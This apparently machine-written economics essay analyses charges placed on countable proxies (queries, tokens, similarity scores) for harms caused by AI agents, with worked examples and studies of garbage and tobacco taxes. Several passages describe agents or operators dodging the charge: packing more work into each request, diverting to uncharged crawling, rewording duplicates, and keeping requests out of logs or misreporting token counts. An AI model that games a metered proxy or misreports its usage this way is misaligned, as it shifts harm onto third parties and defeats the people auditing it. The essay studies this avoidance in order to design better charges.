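# How optimizing AI agents can avoid externality charges levied on a measurable proxy

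## Charges on a measurable proxy, and why they are proposed for AI agents

An externality is a cost that an actor imposes on others and does not pay. The standard remedy in economics, which dates to Arthur Pigou's work of 1920, is to charge the actor, for each unit of the activity, an amount equal to the harm that one more unit does to others. Governments levy such charges on carbon emissions and tobacco. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and legislators proposed similar charges for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision by searching, calling other software and sometimes spending money. Most of these proposals put the charge on a countable proxy for the harm. An agent that minimizes cost may then find ways to lower the count without reducing the harm.

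### One query among many

*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a search index, shared by thousands of agents, where agents look up how to call websites' internal interfaces. Each lookup costs between a tenth of a cent and half a cent, whether or not the agent goes on to buy anything. That fee covers the cost of running the index. When the index is busy, each query also makes other agents wait, and the fee doesn't charge the sender for that delay.

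A little algebra gives the size of the missing charge. Suppose Λ queries arrive per second, each takes W(Λ) seconds on average, and a second of waiting costs h. Waiting then costs hΛW(Λ) in total, and one more query adds

hW(Λ) + hΛW′(Λ).

The first term is the new query's own wait, and the second is the extra wait it causes for everyone else. That extra wait is the externality and therefore the Pigouvian charge. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) computes a congestion price for calls to language models on this principle and adds it to the ordinary cost of the call. Each type of job can then pick its cheapest sequence of models independently of the others. Much of the appeal of a price is that nobody has to plan the whole system if the price is right.

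The right charge is hard to set even in the simplest textbook queue. With random arrivals and capacity for 100 queries a second, W is 1/(100 − Λ). At 50 queries a second, one more query adds 0.02 seconds to the others' total waiting time. At 90 a second it adds 0.9 seconds, forty-five times as much, so a flat fee per query cannot match both delays. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write and that providers usually bill by. Two requests with equal token counts can cause very different delays, depending on when they arrive, how closely they are bunched and what is already cached. Providers correct for some of this. OpenAI, for instance, halves the price of jobs that can wait up to 24 hours.

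A charge's measured base is the countable quantity it is levied on. In the example, the base is queries, and the harm per unit of base is the delay each query causes. Total harm is the number of queries multiplied by the delay per query, but a flat charge per query gives the agent a reason to reduce only the number. An agent that stops asking needless questions reduces both its bill and the delay. If it instead packs ten questions into one heavy query, it pays a tenth of the fee for roughly the same load. Avoidance means lowering the charge due without lowering the harm in proportion, and evasion is avoidance by breaking the rules or misreporting.

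### Why the charge falls on a proxy

Engineers can calculate delay in a queue, but the harms that AI may do to third parties are harder to measure. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) examines eight of them and finds a measurement problem with each. The damage from misinformation is spread thinly over many people and is hard to trace to a particular output. A loss of privacy may stay hidden until someone misuses the data. The expected harm from a model that makes cyberattacks easier is uncertain until an attack happens. Utilities meter water to the gallon, but using a gallon does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one.

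So the charge goes on a proxy. Faivre and Cen ask that the base track the harmful activity as closely as measurement allows, be verifiable from records or reports, and be something the payer can reduce, since otherwise the charge changes nothing. These requirements conflict, because a quantity that is easy to count and reduce may also be easy to reduce without reducing the harm.

Two proxies for the same harm can also lead firms to behave differently. Suppose a government gives tax credits to AI firms that compensate the writers and artists whose work they train on. Faivre and Cen expect a credit based on the total amount paid to produce a few large licensing deals, and one based on the number of creators paid to produce many small payments. For privacy loss and discrimination, they doubt that a charge is right, because pricing a violation implies that some amount of it is acceptable.

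### The proposals

The charges aimed most directly at agents come from a Google DeepMind paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). It considers a future in which general intelligence first emerges from many specialized agents that trade with one another, and proposes that the market itself impose costs on actions that use disproportionate compute, pollute shared information or add to systemic risk. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much of the same group, names two externalities of such trade: the carbon footprint of running the agents and the local consequences of what agents do for their users.

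One proposed charge is a data-ingestion fee. Many agents share a vector database, a store of text passages indexed by meaning, from which an agent fetches relevant passages before it answers. An agent that adds thousands of near-duplicates or unverified summaries makes retrieval less accurate for all the others and increases the computation their queries need. When an agent submits text, an algorithm would compare it with the verified entries already in the store and set the fee. The fee would be high for text that is 95% redundant and low for new, verifiable text.

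The harm here is worse retrieval, but the charge is based largely on a similarity score, which does not always match that harm. Tomašev and colleagues grant that redundancy is sometimes harmless or even desirable, and that wider use would need estimators of information value for each kind of problem. A fee based on similarity alone would also be low for original nonsense, which resembles nothing in the store, and an agent might reword a duplicate until its score drops.

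Tomašev and colleagues also suggest micro-taxes on interactions between agents, modeled on the Tobin tax, a proposed levy on financial transactions to slow rapid trading. When an action costs almost nothing, agents can negotiate by brute force, poll a service rapidly or probe it for weaknesses, and such traffic raises the risk of a sudden crash. They say only that these taxes are "not without risks or downsides". One apparent downside is that a flat tax per interaction charges the same for a useful message as for spam.

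A third corrective charge concerns websites that live on advertising. Hasan (2025), in *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets*, models what happens when people send agents to read such sites for them. A human view is worth v to an advertiser and an agent's view is worth nothing. Advertisers know the share a of visits that come from agents but cannot tell which visits those are, so they pay v(1 − a) for each one. A user gains Δu from delegating, at a private cost c, and delegates whenever c < Δu. Each delegation also costs publishers v in revenue and brings the AI provider a profit of m, so society gains from it only when c < Δu − v + m. A fee τ per delegation moves the user's cut-off to Δu − τ, and the private and social cut-offs coincide when

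τ = v − m.

If a human view is worth 2 cents and the provider earns half a cent, the fee is 1.5 cents. A government could levy it as a tax, or publishers with the right to block agents could collectively demand it as an access fee.

The formula is simple only if each delegation displaces one human visit, which is not the case when an agent reads forty pages for a single task. Charging for delegated visits also requires someone to recognize them. Advertisers in the model cannot, so either the AI provider would have to count them or publishers would have to detect them.

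Other proposals fall further up the supply chain. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists Pigouvian taxes on data centers' electricity, on the carbon emissions of AI, and on each company's FLOPs, the arithmetic operations its computers perform. Faivre and Cen compare three bases for the burden that data centers place on local power and water supplies:

- A tax on tokens, or on calls to a model through its programming interface, follows use. It misses the training of new models, and it gives firms a reason to move work onto computers that bypass the metered interface.
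- A tax on purchases of data-center compute reaches both training and use. A large firm can escape it by building its own data center. Extending the tax to internal use would close that gap, but only at a fixed rate per unit, because internal use has no sale price of which to take a percentage.
- An excise on electricity and water covers everything the data center does. Its cost reaches developers and users only indirectly, through higher prices, and firms may move their computing to places with lower taxes.

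Faivre and Cen leave the choice open. But a broad charge has a drawback when the aim is to influence how agents behave. A tax per kilowatt-hour reaches an individual agent, if at all, as a slightly higher token price, and the agent can't tell from that price which of its actions did the harm.

Most token taxes are instead meant to raise money. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge at the point of sale, set as a percentage of the tokens' price, out of concern that automation will shrink the wages on which governments depend for revenue. H.R. 10044, a bill in the US House of Representatives, has the same aim. It would take 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever yields more, and its rates would rise with unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

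| Charge | Measured base | Main aim | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-ingestion fee | Similarity of new text to stored entries | Correct harm to shared information | Tomašev and colleagues |
| Micro-tax | Interactions between agents | Correct spam and the risk of sudden crashes | Tomašev and colleagues |
| Per-delegation fee | Visits delegated to agents | Correct publishers' loss of advertising revenue | Hasan |
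| Compute tax | Data-center compute, by price or by time | Correct the burden on local power and water | Faivre and Cen |
| Resource excise | Kilowatt-hours and gallons | Correct the burden on local power and water | Faivre and Cen |
| Token tax | Billed tokens | Raise revenue | Irwin and colleagues |
| H.R. 10044 | Token value or AI revenue | Raise revenue for job creation | Osmonbekov |

The aims overlap. *AI Cap-and-Trade* welcomes the token tax as a penalty on wasteful use, and Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, argues that taxes can both raise revenue and make data centers bear the costs they impose on communities. Still, whether a tax base is good depends on the aim. Irwin and colleagues prefer tokens to FLOPs partly because a provider that halves the computing behind a thousand tokens would also halve its FLOP tax, although those tokens displace as much human work as before.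 Someone who wants to save electricity would prefer FLOPs, because the charge would be meant to encourage that reduction in computing.

Avoidance is also harder to detect with a corrective charge than with a revenue tax. When firms avoid a revenue tax, the government can see the shortfall in revenue, but when they avoid a corrective charge, the count falls, as it would if the charge had worked.

### Who does the optimizing

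The agent itself may respond to the charge when its instructions or training reward a lower bill. During a task, it can choose to make one long call or five short ones, or to try another service.

The operator, meaning the person or firm that runs the agent and pays its bills, may do the optimizing instead. *Cortex* (2025) estimates that a large service whose agents make ten tool calls per user query, at half a cent a call, would pay about $150,000 a day in fees, 40 to 80 times what it spends on its graphics processors. *Cortex* proposes a cache that keeps retrieved knowledge and reuses it for requests with a similar meaning. This reduces the load on the outside service as well as the operator's bill, so a Pigouvian charge should encourage it. But an operator with a bill that large has reason to look at every other way of cutting it, and can reconfigure the agent even if the agent itself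 does not respond to prices.

Only the company that runs a model sees the whole process by which it generates text, and Irwin and colleagues point out that this company can misreport the number of tokens. Overreporting increases what customers pay, while underreporting reduces the tax. The company could also secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer paid for. Better training of agents would not prevent any of this, so Irwin and colleagues build their scheme around audits.

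All of these charges act on the agent from outside. AI safety researchers have also tried to discourage side effects by adding an impact penalty to the agent's own objective. The penalty subtracts reward when the agent changes the world more than its task requires. The change is measured against a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

A price has a practical advantage over such a penalty term because it can apply to agents whose objectives nobody outside the operator's firm can inspect or edit. Whether it can replace the penalty depends on how an optimizing agent can lower a charge without lowering the harm, and on how far people, firms and automated software have done so when they faced charges of this kind.

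## How a cost-minimizing agent responds when only part of the harm is charged

For example, an agent that researches questions for its operator's users can send requests to the shared search index or crawl websites itself. Each crawl burdens the server of the site it visits, but crawls are harder to count than requests, so suppose the charge applies only to requests.

An agent makes x requests and y crawls. Each request does f₁ of harm to others and each crawl does f₂, so the total harm is f₁x + f₂y. The agent pays t per request. Because it is instructed to finish the work cheaply, its choices depend on t but not on f₁ or f₂.

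### Four responses

The agent or its operator can lower the charge due in four ways:

- Do less. The agent drops requests that weren't worth the price, or reuses an answer it already has. Here x falls and nothing else gets worse.
- Do more harm per charged unit. The agent packs more questions into each request, so x falls but f₁ rises.
- Shift to uncharged harm. The agent crawls websites instead of querying the index, so y rises as x falls. Sending the same requests to a provider or country outside the charge's reach is a form of this response, because the harm carries on where nobody pays for it.
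- Alter the reading. The operator gets some requests miscounted or leaves them out of the log. The bill falls while x, y and f₁ stay as they were.

For small changes, total harm H changes by

ΔH = f₁Δx + xΔf₁ + f₂Δy.

Whoever runs the meter observes only Δx, plus any error in the reading.

### The best rate when the agent can divert

The first case is diversion alone, with f₁ fixed and an accurate meter. The agent sends a request whenever it is worth at least t to the users, after ordinary costs. If t rises slightly, the agent gives up a request worth about t, which spares other people f₁ of harm. But the agent then makes d extra crawls, which do d·f₂ of harm. The diversion ratio d is the number of units of an uncharged activity that appear for each charged unit given up.

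The extra crawls add almost nothing to what users get, because crawling is free of the charge and the agent was already making every crawl that was worth its cost. The payment also drops out of the sum, since what the operator pays, somebody else receives. So raising the charge is worthwhile as long as f₁ − d·f₂ is greater than t, and the best rate is

t* = f₁ − d·f₂.

When a charge can reach only part of the harm, economists call the best available rate a second-best charge. The formula goes back to *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities* (Green and Sheshinski, 1976), and *Essays in Environmental and Public Economics* (Tarduno, 2022) builds on it to set road tolls.

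In a hypothetical example, an agent sends 1,000 requests when there is no charge and 100 fewer for each cent charged per request. Each request does 4 cents of harm, and each crawl does 6 cents. The agent replaces half of the requests it gives up with crawls, so d = 0.5, and diversion lowers the best charge from 4 cents to 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 cent.

At a charge of 1 cent, the agent drops 100 requests and adds 50 crawls. Harm falls by 400 cents at the index and rises by 300 cents at the websites, a net reduction of 100 cents. The dropped requests were worth between nothing and 1 cent each, or half a cent on average, so users lose 50 cents. That leaves a net gain of 50 cents.

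If the regulator ignores crawling and charges the full 4 cents per request, the agent drops 400 requests and adds 200 crawls. Harm falls by 1,600 − 1,200 = 400 cents. The dropped requests were worth 2 cents each on average, so users lose 800 cents, and the charge leaves everyone together 400 cents worse off. The meter shows a 40% drop in requests. Multiplying the 400 dropped requests by 4 cents would give 1,600 cents of harm avoided, four times the true figure.

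The result depends heavily on the diversion ratio:

| Crawls added per request given up (d) | Harm avoided per request given up | Best charge | Net gain at the best charge | Net result of a 4-cent charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 cents | 4 cents | 800 cents | gain of 800 cents |
| 1/3 | 2 cents | 2 cents | 200 cents | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 cent | 1 cent | 50 cents | loss of 400 cents |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | loss of 800 cents |
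| 5/6 | −1 cent | −1 cent (a subsidy) | 50 cents | loss of 1,200 cents |

When d is above 2/3, any charge on requests raises total harm, because the crawls that replace a request do more damage than the request did. The best policy would then be to subsidize the index to draw the agent away from crawling. If the agent instead moves requests to an uncharged server and does the same harm there, f₂ equals f₁ and the best charge is (1 − d)f₁. That charge is 2 cents if half of the requests the agent gives up on the charged server move to the uncharged one.

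Uncertainty about d isn't by itself a reason to discount the charge further, at least in this simple model. If d is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3, the best charge is still 1 cent, the same as if d were known to be 1/2. That charge gains 150 cents in the good case and loses 50 in the bad one.

Learning the average diversion ratio is harder, because someone has to observe crawling, which the meter doesn't cover, before and after the price changes. The average may also go out of date, since an agent without a crawling tool has a ratio near zero, but that can rise once its operator installs one.

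Diversion adds harm only for the requests the agent gives up, but packing more into each request raises f₁, which adds harm on every request the agent still sends. In the earlier example of a 1-cent charge with d = 0.5, if the charge also raises the harm of each remaining request from 4 cents to 4.1, that adds 90 cents across 900 requests. Total harm then falls by 10 cents instead of 100, while users still lose 50 cents. If harm per request keeps rising by a tenth of a cent for each cent of charge, the best charge is zero.

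Under-recording requests weakens the charge and makes it look more effective than it is. Suppose the operator can keep a quarter of its requests out of the log at no cost. A 4-cent charge then works like a 3-cent charge, and the agent sends 700 requests instead of 1,000. The log shows only 525, so recorded requests have fallen by 47.5% while real requests have fallen by 30%.

### One price for unequal harms

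So far every request has done the same amount of harm, but a flat charge usually has to cover requests that do different amounts. Diamond (1973) showed in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* that the best flat rate for a congested facility is an average of the harms different users cause, weighted by how strongly each user's demand responds to the price.

Suppose half of the 1,000 requests are light ones that do 1 cent of harm, and half are heavy ones that do 7 cents. The plain average is 4 cents. If each cent of charge removes 80 light requests and 20 heavy ones, Diamond's rule gives

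(80 × 1 + 20 × 7) / 100 = 2.2 cents.

If the 80 and the 20 are swapped, so that the heavy requests are the responsive ones, the right flat charge is 5.8 cents. The charge does good only through the requests it changes, so the harm of requests the agent will send at any price shouldn't count. An agent told to save money would probably drop trivial lookups first, because little depends on them. If those lookups are also light, the right flat charge is well below average harm.

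Diamond's rule gets more complicated when users respond to congestion as well as price. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012), a set of course notes on Diamond's paper, gives an example with two drivers who harm each other. One driver cares about the toll and the other about traffic. At a price of 1, adding a toll of 0.1 makes the price-sensitive driver drive about 17% less. Because the road is emptier, the other driver drives about 16% more despite the toll. The best toll in this example is exactly zero, even though both drivers cause harm.

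A shared search index could work the same way. When a charge drives away one operator's agents, the queue gets shorter, and agents that had stayed away because of the delay may come back. Diamond concludes that the price should be lower when the users who do the most harm are insensitive to price and sensitive to congestion. A rich operator running time-critical agents might be such a user.

### Substitutes and unmeasured work

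A well-known result on taxing harmful goods doesn't show that another tax could fix diversion while the charge on requests stays at 4 cents, because its assumptions rule diversion out. Agnar Sandmo showed in 1975 that the damage from a harmful good should affect only the tax on that good, with other taxes set as if the damage didn't exist. Kopczuk (2003), in *A Note on Optimal Taxation in the Presence of Externalities*, extended this separation to most standard models of taxation, provided that the government can tax the externality directly. Governments charge for a proxy when they can't. Shinotsuka and Sumino (2005), in a paper of the same title, point out that the usual derivation also assumes independent demands, which here means that a price on requests has no effect on crawling (d = 0).

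Green and Sheshinski studied policies that act on markets related to a harmful activity. If a government can't charge for the activity directly, it can act through the activity's substitutes and complements, for instance by making a cleaner substitute cheaper. They found that this can be the better approach even when a direct charge is available, and they constructed an example in which the best policy uses only indirect measures.

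Electric cars are a practical case in which the second-best charge might be negative. They wear out roads and add to traffic, which is a reason to tax them by the mile, but such a tax pushes some people back to gasoline cars. Davis and Sallee, in *Should Electric Vehicle Drivers Pay a Mileage Tax?*, argue that because gasoline tends to be underpriced, a low or even negative mileage tax might be justified. In the formula, x is the electric mile, y is the gasoline mile, and d·f₂ may exceed f₁.

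Employers have a version of the same problem. Many employment contracts pay a fixed wage even when the employer has a good measure of output and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, argue that this is because most jobs include several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. A teacher paid by test scores, for example, may spend less time on whatever the test leaves out. If risk plays no part, the best bonus for a measured task equals the value of that task minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. This is the second-best formula with benefits in place of harms, and a fixed wage corresponds to a charge of zero.

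Their result suggests that a strong incentive may not suit a highly responsive agent. Responsiveness helps when the agent reduces the harmful activity, but the agent may be just as quick to divert work to activity that isn't charged. A regulator who sees requests fall by 40% after a small charge knows that the agent is sensitive to price, but still has to find out where the work went.

Charging for crawls as well would reduce the problem if someone could count them, but the agent's next-best uncharged activity would then take the place of y.

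### How much of the gain a proxy recovers

The numbers for the search index are made up, but economists have studied how well real proxy charges work. They usually compare the best feasible charge with an ideal one that matches the harm in every case. The studies below estimate how well-chosen rates affect people and firms, not AI agents, and actual governments may choose worse rates.

A uniform gasoline tax charges every gallon the same, although a gallon burned in an old, dirty car pollutes the air more than one burned in a clean car. Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, estimate that even the best uniform tax removes less than a third of the welfare loss from this pollution. They attribute this to differences between drivers in the harm they do and how they respond to price.

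Tarduno studied a proposed toll for entering central San Francisco at peak hours, which drivers could avoid by going around the zone or traveling at a different time. Tarduno estimated how often they would do so using toll records from 2010, when the Bay Area raised its bridge tolls and introduced a peak price on the busiest bridge. Trips that did more damage were more sensitive to price, which by Diamond's rule would alone put the best toll above the average damage. But diversion lowered the best toll by much more, to between $2 and $3, about half of the $4 to $6 of damage from an average trip. Even at that rate, the toll would achieve only 28% of the welfare gain from charging each trip for its own damage.

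Tarduno estimates that a toll that varied by the hour would improve on peak-only pricing by $146 million a year in San Francisco and $286 million in New York. In each of the three cities studied, though, hourly tolls would still deliver less than half of the possible gain.

The broadest comparison comes from Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*. They found a way to estimate the share of the gain that a proxy recovers without first measuring how people respond to prices. The method takes three steps:

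1. List the products and estimate the true harm of each one.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts harm from the quantity the policy charges for. The height of the line at each product is the tax that the product would pay under the best policy of this kind.
3. Compute R², the share of the variation in harm that the line accounts for. Under the method's assumptions, R² is also the share of the welfare gain that the policy recovers. The comparison runs from a flat tax equal to the average harm, which scores 0, to a perfect tax on each product, which scores 1.

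This works because the loss from a wrong tax grows with the square of the error. If a product's tax is off by e cents, and each cent of tax changes purchases by k units, people buy ke units too many or too few. The average loss on each of those units is e/2 cents, so the total loss is ½ke². Least squares also minimizes a sum of squared errors, so the best-fitting line is the tax schedule with the smallest loss.

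Fuel-economy rules in effect tax a car according to the gasoline it uses per mile, but its lifetime emissions also depend on how many miles it is driven before it is scrapped. Jacobsen and colleagues estimated those miles from odometer readings in California's smog inspections. They found that models with the same rating had very different lifetimes, and that the rules recovered only about a quarter to a third of the possible gain. For cars of the 1990 model year, a perfect tax on each model would have been worth about $3.5 billion and the best fuel-economy rule about $0.8 billion.

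Some electricity tariffs score worse. They address a mismatch between price and production cost rather than an externality, but the same method applies. A higher price from 2 to 6 p.m. recovered 4% of the gain from prices that follow the wholesale market hour by hour. A tariff with a separate price for every combination of hour, weekday and month recovered 43%. For a search index whose load varies unpredictably, a timetable of fees might also fail to account for most of the delay.

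The imperfection mattered little in two other cases. In one, US fuel-economy rules still relied on laboratory tests from 1978, although the government had adopted better tests for consumer labels. Once corrected for their average bias, the old ratings achieved more than 95% of the gain possible with the new ones. The remaining errors varied across car models in ways buyers had little reason to care about.

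The other case is a national tax on refrigerators based on their electricity use. A kilowatt-hour causes more carbon emissions in some regions than in others, but the tax rate would be the same everywhere. The tax would still recover 90% to 96% of the gain, depending on how finely one divides the country into regions. Within a region, every refrigerator's tax is wrong in the same direction, so the error does little to distort the choice between models. Almost every household owns a refrigerator, so the error hardly changes the number sold either. People also don't buy a refrigerator in one region to run it in another.

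The refrigerator result therefore depends on buyers having few ways to exploit the error. Computing operators can often exploit it by sending a job to whichever region has the lowest tax relative to the damage.

### Why a good fit can fail once agents pay by it

This method could mislead a provider choosing a measured base for AI agents, because it would rely on calls that operators designed when tokens carried no such charge. The provider could record the electricity behind a sample of calls and recommend a token charge if token counts predict it with a high R². But that relationship might not hold once the charge gives operators a reason to redesign their calls.

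Suppose a provider samples three jobs that use 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens and do 1, 2 and 3 cents of harm. Tokens predict harm perfectly, so R² is 1 and the provider charges 1 cent per thousand tokens. The operator then rewrites the largest job as a 1,000-token call that starts a long search on the provider's servers. The search generates no billed tokens, and the job still does 3 cents of harm. The jobs now use 1,000, 2,000 and 1,000 tokens, so a line fitted to predict harm from tokens is flat and R² is 0. The operator pays 4 cents instead of 6 for the same total harm.

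Jacobsen and colleagues explicitly assume that a tax doesn't change the harm of each product, which fails here. They also leave out technological change and the entry of new products, and call their model short-run. This is reasonable for a car already on the market, whose design a new tax can't alter, but an agent's call is closer to a product that the buyer redesigns at each purchase.

The method also assumes that errors in the tax are unrelated to which products people treat as substitutes, though this assumption mattered little for cars. Jacobsen and colleagues tested it by simulating different patterns of substitution for the 1990 model year, where the original estimate was 24% of the gain. The share fell to 19% when cars with similar fuel economy were closer substitutes, and rose to 27% when cars with similar lifetimes were. It was 23% with patterns taken from earlier research on brand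 and class loyalty.

The estimate held up fairly well in simulations where buyers switched among existing cars, but those simulations don't cover changes in the harm each product does. With an agent, the risk is that such changes will follow a pattern. A cost-minimizing agent favors calls that get a lot done for a small charge, regardless of the harm they do. If doing more takes more computing, the agent will tend to pick calls whose harm is high for their token count, which are the ones the line undercharges.

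Still, a proxy can remain useful long after charges are based on it. Carmakers had reason to design for the 1978 fuel-economy test throughout the three decades before the government introduced a new procedure. By then, the old ratings had become too optimistic, by an average of about $1,700 in fuel costs over a car's life, but they still predicted the new ratings with an R² above 0.97. Cars take years to redesign, and a carmaker that wants a better rating usually has to build a more efficient car. By contrast, an operator can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, and a shorter prompt may require just as much computing.

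## Doing more harm per charged unit

An agent that packs more into each request lowers the count, x, but raises the harm per request, f₁. If the count falls by a fraction a, total harm f₁x stays the same when harm per request rises by a fraction a/(1 − a). That is an 11% rise when the count falls by 10%, and a 100% rise when it falls by 50%.

An agent with a fixed amount of work can cancel the whole effect of a per-request charge by putting more work into each request, as long as the harm comes from the work and not from the number of requests. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 questions answered, each doing 3 cents of harm, and puts i of them in each request. Each request does 3i cents of harm, but the agent makes only 1,000/i requests, so the total is 3,000 cents whatever i is.

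Usually a request also does some harm of its own, for instance by starting a new search. If that adds 1 cent, a request with a single question does 4 cents of harm, as in the earlier example. Packing has a cost for the operator too, because answers get worse when the model handles many questions at once. Say each question loses 0.04 cents of value for every other question in the same request. With a charge of t cents per request, the operator's cost per question is

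t/i + 0.04(i − 1),

which is lowest when i = √(t/0.04) = 5√t.

A charge of 4 cents therefore leads the agent to put ten questions in each request. The number of requests falls by 90%, from 1,000 to 100, but harm falls by only 22.5%, from 4,000 cents to 3,100. As in the diversion example, estimating the reduction in harm from the drop in requests would give four times the true figure. The worse answers cost users 360 cents, so the net gain is 540 cents.

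A charge of 1 cent does better. The agent packs five questions into each request, which avoids 800 cents of harm and loses 160 cents of value. This is the best charge here because packing only avoids the 1 cent of harm that each request does by itself. Without that per-request harm, any charge high enough to cause packing would make answers worse without reducing harm. If one big request did more harm than ten small ones, for example by blocking a queue, the charge would increase total harm.

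### Garbage by the bag

Household garbage is a simple physical case. On July 1, 1992, Charlottesville, Virginia, began charging 80 cents for each 32-gallon bag or can left at the curb. Fullerton and Kinnaman counted and weighed the garbage of 75 households before and after the change (*Household Responses to Pricing Garbage by the Bag*, 1996). The number of containers per person fell by 37%, but the weight fell by only 14%.

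Much of the difference came from people squashing more into each container. An earlier version of the study, *Household Demand for Garbage and Recycling Collection* (1994), reports a 32% increase in weight per container. People in Seattle had done the same when the city introduced one of the first charges of this kind, and the practice became known as the "Seattle Stomp". Stomping saves no landfill space, because the collectors compact the garbage anyway. Some Charlottesville households also used oversized containers, which still needed only one sticker.

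Even the 14% overstates the benefit. The average person put out 1.52 pounds less garbage a week and recycled 0.58 pounds more, but Fullerton and Kinnaman estimate that illegal dumping accounted for 28% to 43% of the reduction in garbage. Excluding the dumped garbage, the reduction was only 8% to 10% of the original weight, about a quarter of the percentage drop in the number of containers.

The households were volunteers from 400 that were invited, and they already recycled more than the city average. They may have had less left to recycle than others, so the sample could understate the good response as well as the bad one. Still, Fullerton and Kinnaman calculated that the program would be worth having only if running it cost less than 10% of the money it raised.

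### Cigarettes and nicotine

A smoker can get more nicotine from a cigarette by taking more puffs, inhaling more deeply or covering the ventilation holes in the filter. Most economic studies of tobacco taxes had counted cigarettes, which misses these differences. Adda and Cornaglia (2005), in *Taxes, Cigarette Consumption and Smoking Intensity*, instead used levels of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine and which remains measurable long enough to indicate regular intake. Nicotine intake is a proxy here for harm that falls mainly on the smokers themselves, so the study is evidence about how people respond to a charge per unit, not about how well a tax corrects an externality.

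Their model treats nicotine intake as the number of cigarettes smoked times the nicotine drawn from each. Smokers dislike smoking harder. A higher price makes them do so only if an extra 1% of nicotine would reduce the value of a further dose by more than 1%, which means they are already fairly close to having enough. Heavy smokers are more likely to meet that condition. An agent with a fixed job, such as answering 1,000 questions, also meets it, because one more answer is worth nothing to it.

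Adda and Cornaglia used a US health survey of 20,050 people, 4,641 of them smokers. For their main estimates, they used data from 1988 to 1994 and compared smokers in the same state under different tax rates, adjusting for nationwide trends. A 10% higher tax was associated with 4.7% more nicotine per cigarette. The changes in the number of cigarettes and in total nicotine were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

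A response of 4.7% looks implausibly large. A 10% higher tax raised the price of cigarettes by only about 1.5%, so a 4.7% response would mean that smokers drew 3% more from each cigarette for every 1% increase in price. Data from 1999 and 2000 gave a much smaller figure, 1.1%. Those data also recorded the length and nicotine content of the cigarettes, and adjusting for these hardly changed the result. Most of the response therefore seems to have come from smokers changing how they smoked rather than switching brands.

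The *American Economic Review* published the article in 2006 and a comment of the same title challenging it in 2012. In the comment, Abrevaya and Puzzello (2012) repeated the analysis with more smokers from the same survey and years. They also corrected the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate. All smokers in a state face the same tax, which changes little from year to year, so thousands of smokers provide far fewer independent observations than the original calculation assumed. Abrevaya and Puzzello concluded that the article's findings "are not robust".

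In their reply, Adda and Cornaglia (2012) accepted the correction to the standard errors and extended the data to 2006, which added many more tax changes. The smokers added in the comment came partly from tobacco-growing states, where taxes were low and barely changed, so they contributed little information about the effect of a tax change.

| Change for a 10% higher tax | Cigarettes per smoker | Nicotine per cigarette | Total nicotine per smoker |
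|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, 1988–1994 | −2.0% | +4.7%† | +2.8% |
| Larger sample, same years, unweighted | 0.0% | +0.6% | +0.6% |
| Larger sample, same years, weighted | −0.6% | +2.3%† | +1.7% |
| Extended sample, 1988–2006, weighted | −0.9%† | +0.7%† | −0.2% |

† means distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, by the standard errors used at the time. The weights make the sample representative of the US population.

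So the compensation still appears in the longer data, at about a seventh of its original size. It offsets most of the fall in cigarettes, because that fall is also small. The estimate for total nicotine remains imprecise, and the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.9%, as large as the fall in cigarettes, to a rise of 0.5%.

A change in who smokes could produce the same pattern. If people who draw little nicotine from each cigarette quit first, the average nicotine drawn per cigarette rises among the remaining smokers, even though nobody smokes more intensively. Adda and Cornaglia checked this by looking only at smokers who had started before the age of 17, who are less likely to quit, and found a slightly larger effect of 1.1%. They also used a separate study that followed about 1,500 young smokers for up to 15 years, in which higher taxes didn't seem to make less intensive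 smokers quit first, though the comparison was imprecise.

The figures in the table cover only people who still smoke. In the 15-year study, a 10% higher tax was associated with a quitting rate about 6% higher, although the effect was weaker and uncertain once Adda and Cornaglia controlled for each year separately. A tobacco tax can therefore reduce total harm by making people quit, even if those who keep smoking take in as much nicotine as before. A charge on an agent's requests could likewise do some good by ending jobs that weren't worth running, even as the agent fits more work into each request for the remaining jobs.

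How much harm anyone can do per charged unit depends on how much the unit can hold. *A review of the evidence on cigarettes with reduced addictiveness potential* compares two kinds of cigarette. "Light" cigarettes had ventilation holes that lowered the nicotine reading on a testing machine, but the tobacco contained the normal amount, and smokers got more of it by taking bigger puffs or blocking the holes. Other cigarettes have very little nicotine in the tobacco itself, so smokers can hardly make up the difference by drawing harder. In a six-week trial, people assigned to the cigarettes with the least nicotine didn't compensate by smoking more, and ended up smoking 25% to 40% fewer cigarettes a day than people with normal ones.

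### One prompt, hours of work

Users can pack far more into a prompt to an AI agent than into a cigarette or a garbage bag. GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, learned this from its coding assistant, Copilot. Until June 2026, it billed heavier use by the "premium request". The $10 monthly plan included 300 requests, and each extra one cost 4 cents. Only the user's own prompts counted, so the agent could search files, run tests and call other tools to finish the task at no further charge. More powerful models used up requests faster, but the price didn't depend on how long the agent worked.

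GitHub (2025) went further that July with an agent that works on a task in the background and then proposes code changes. A whole session would now count as one request, however complex the task. GitHub told customers they could delegate up to 20 times as many tasks on the same allowance.

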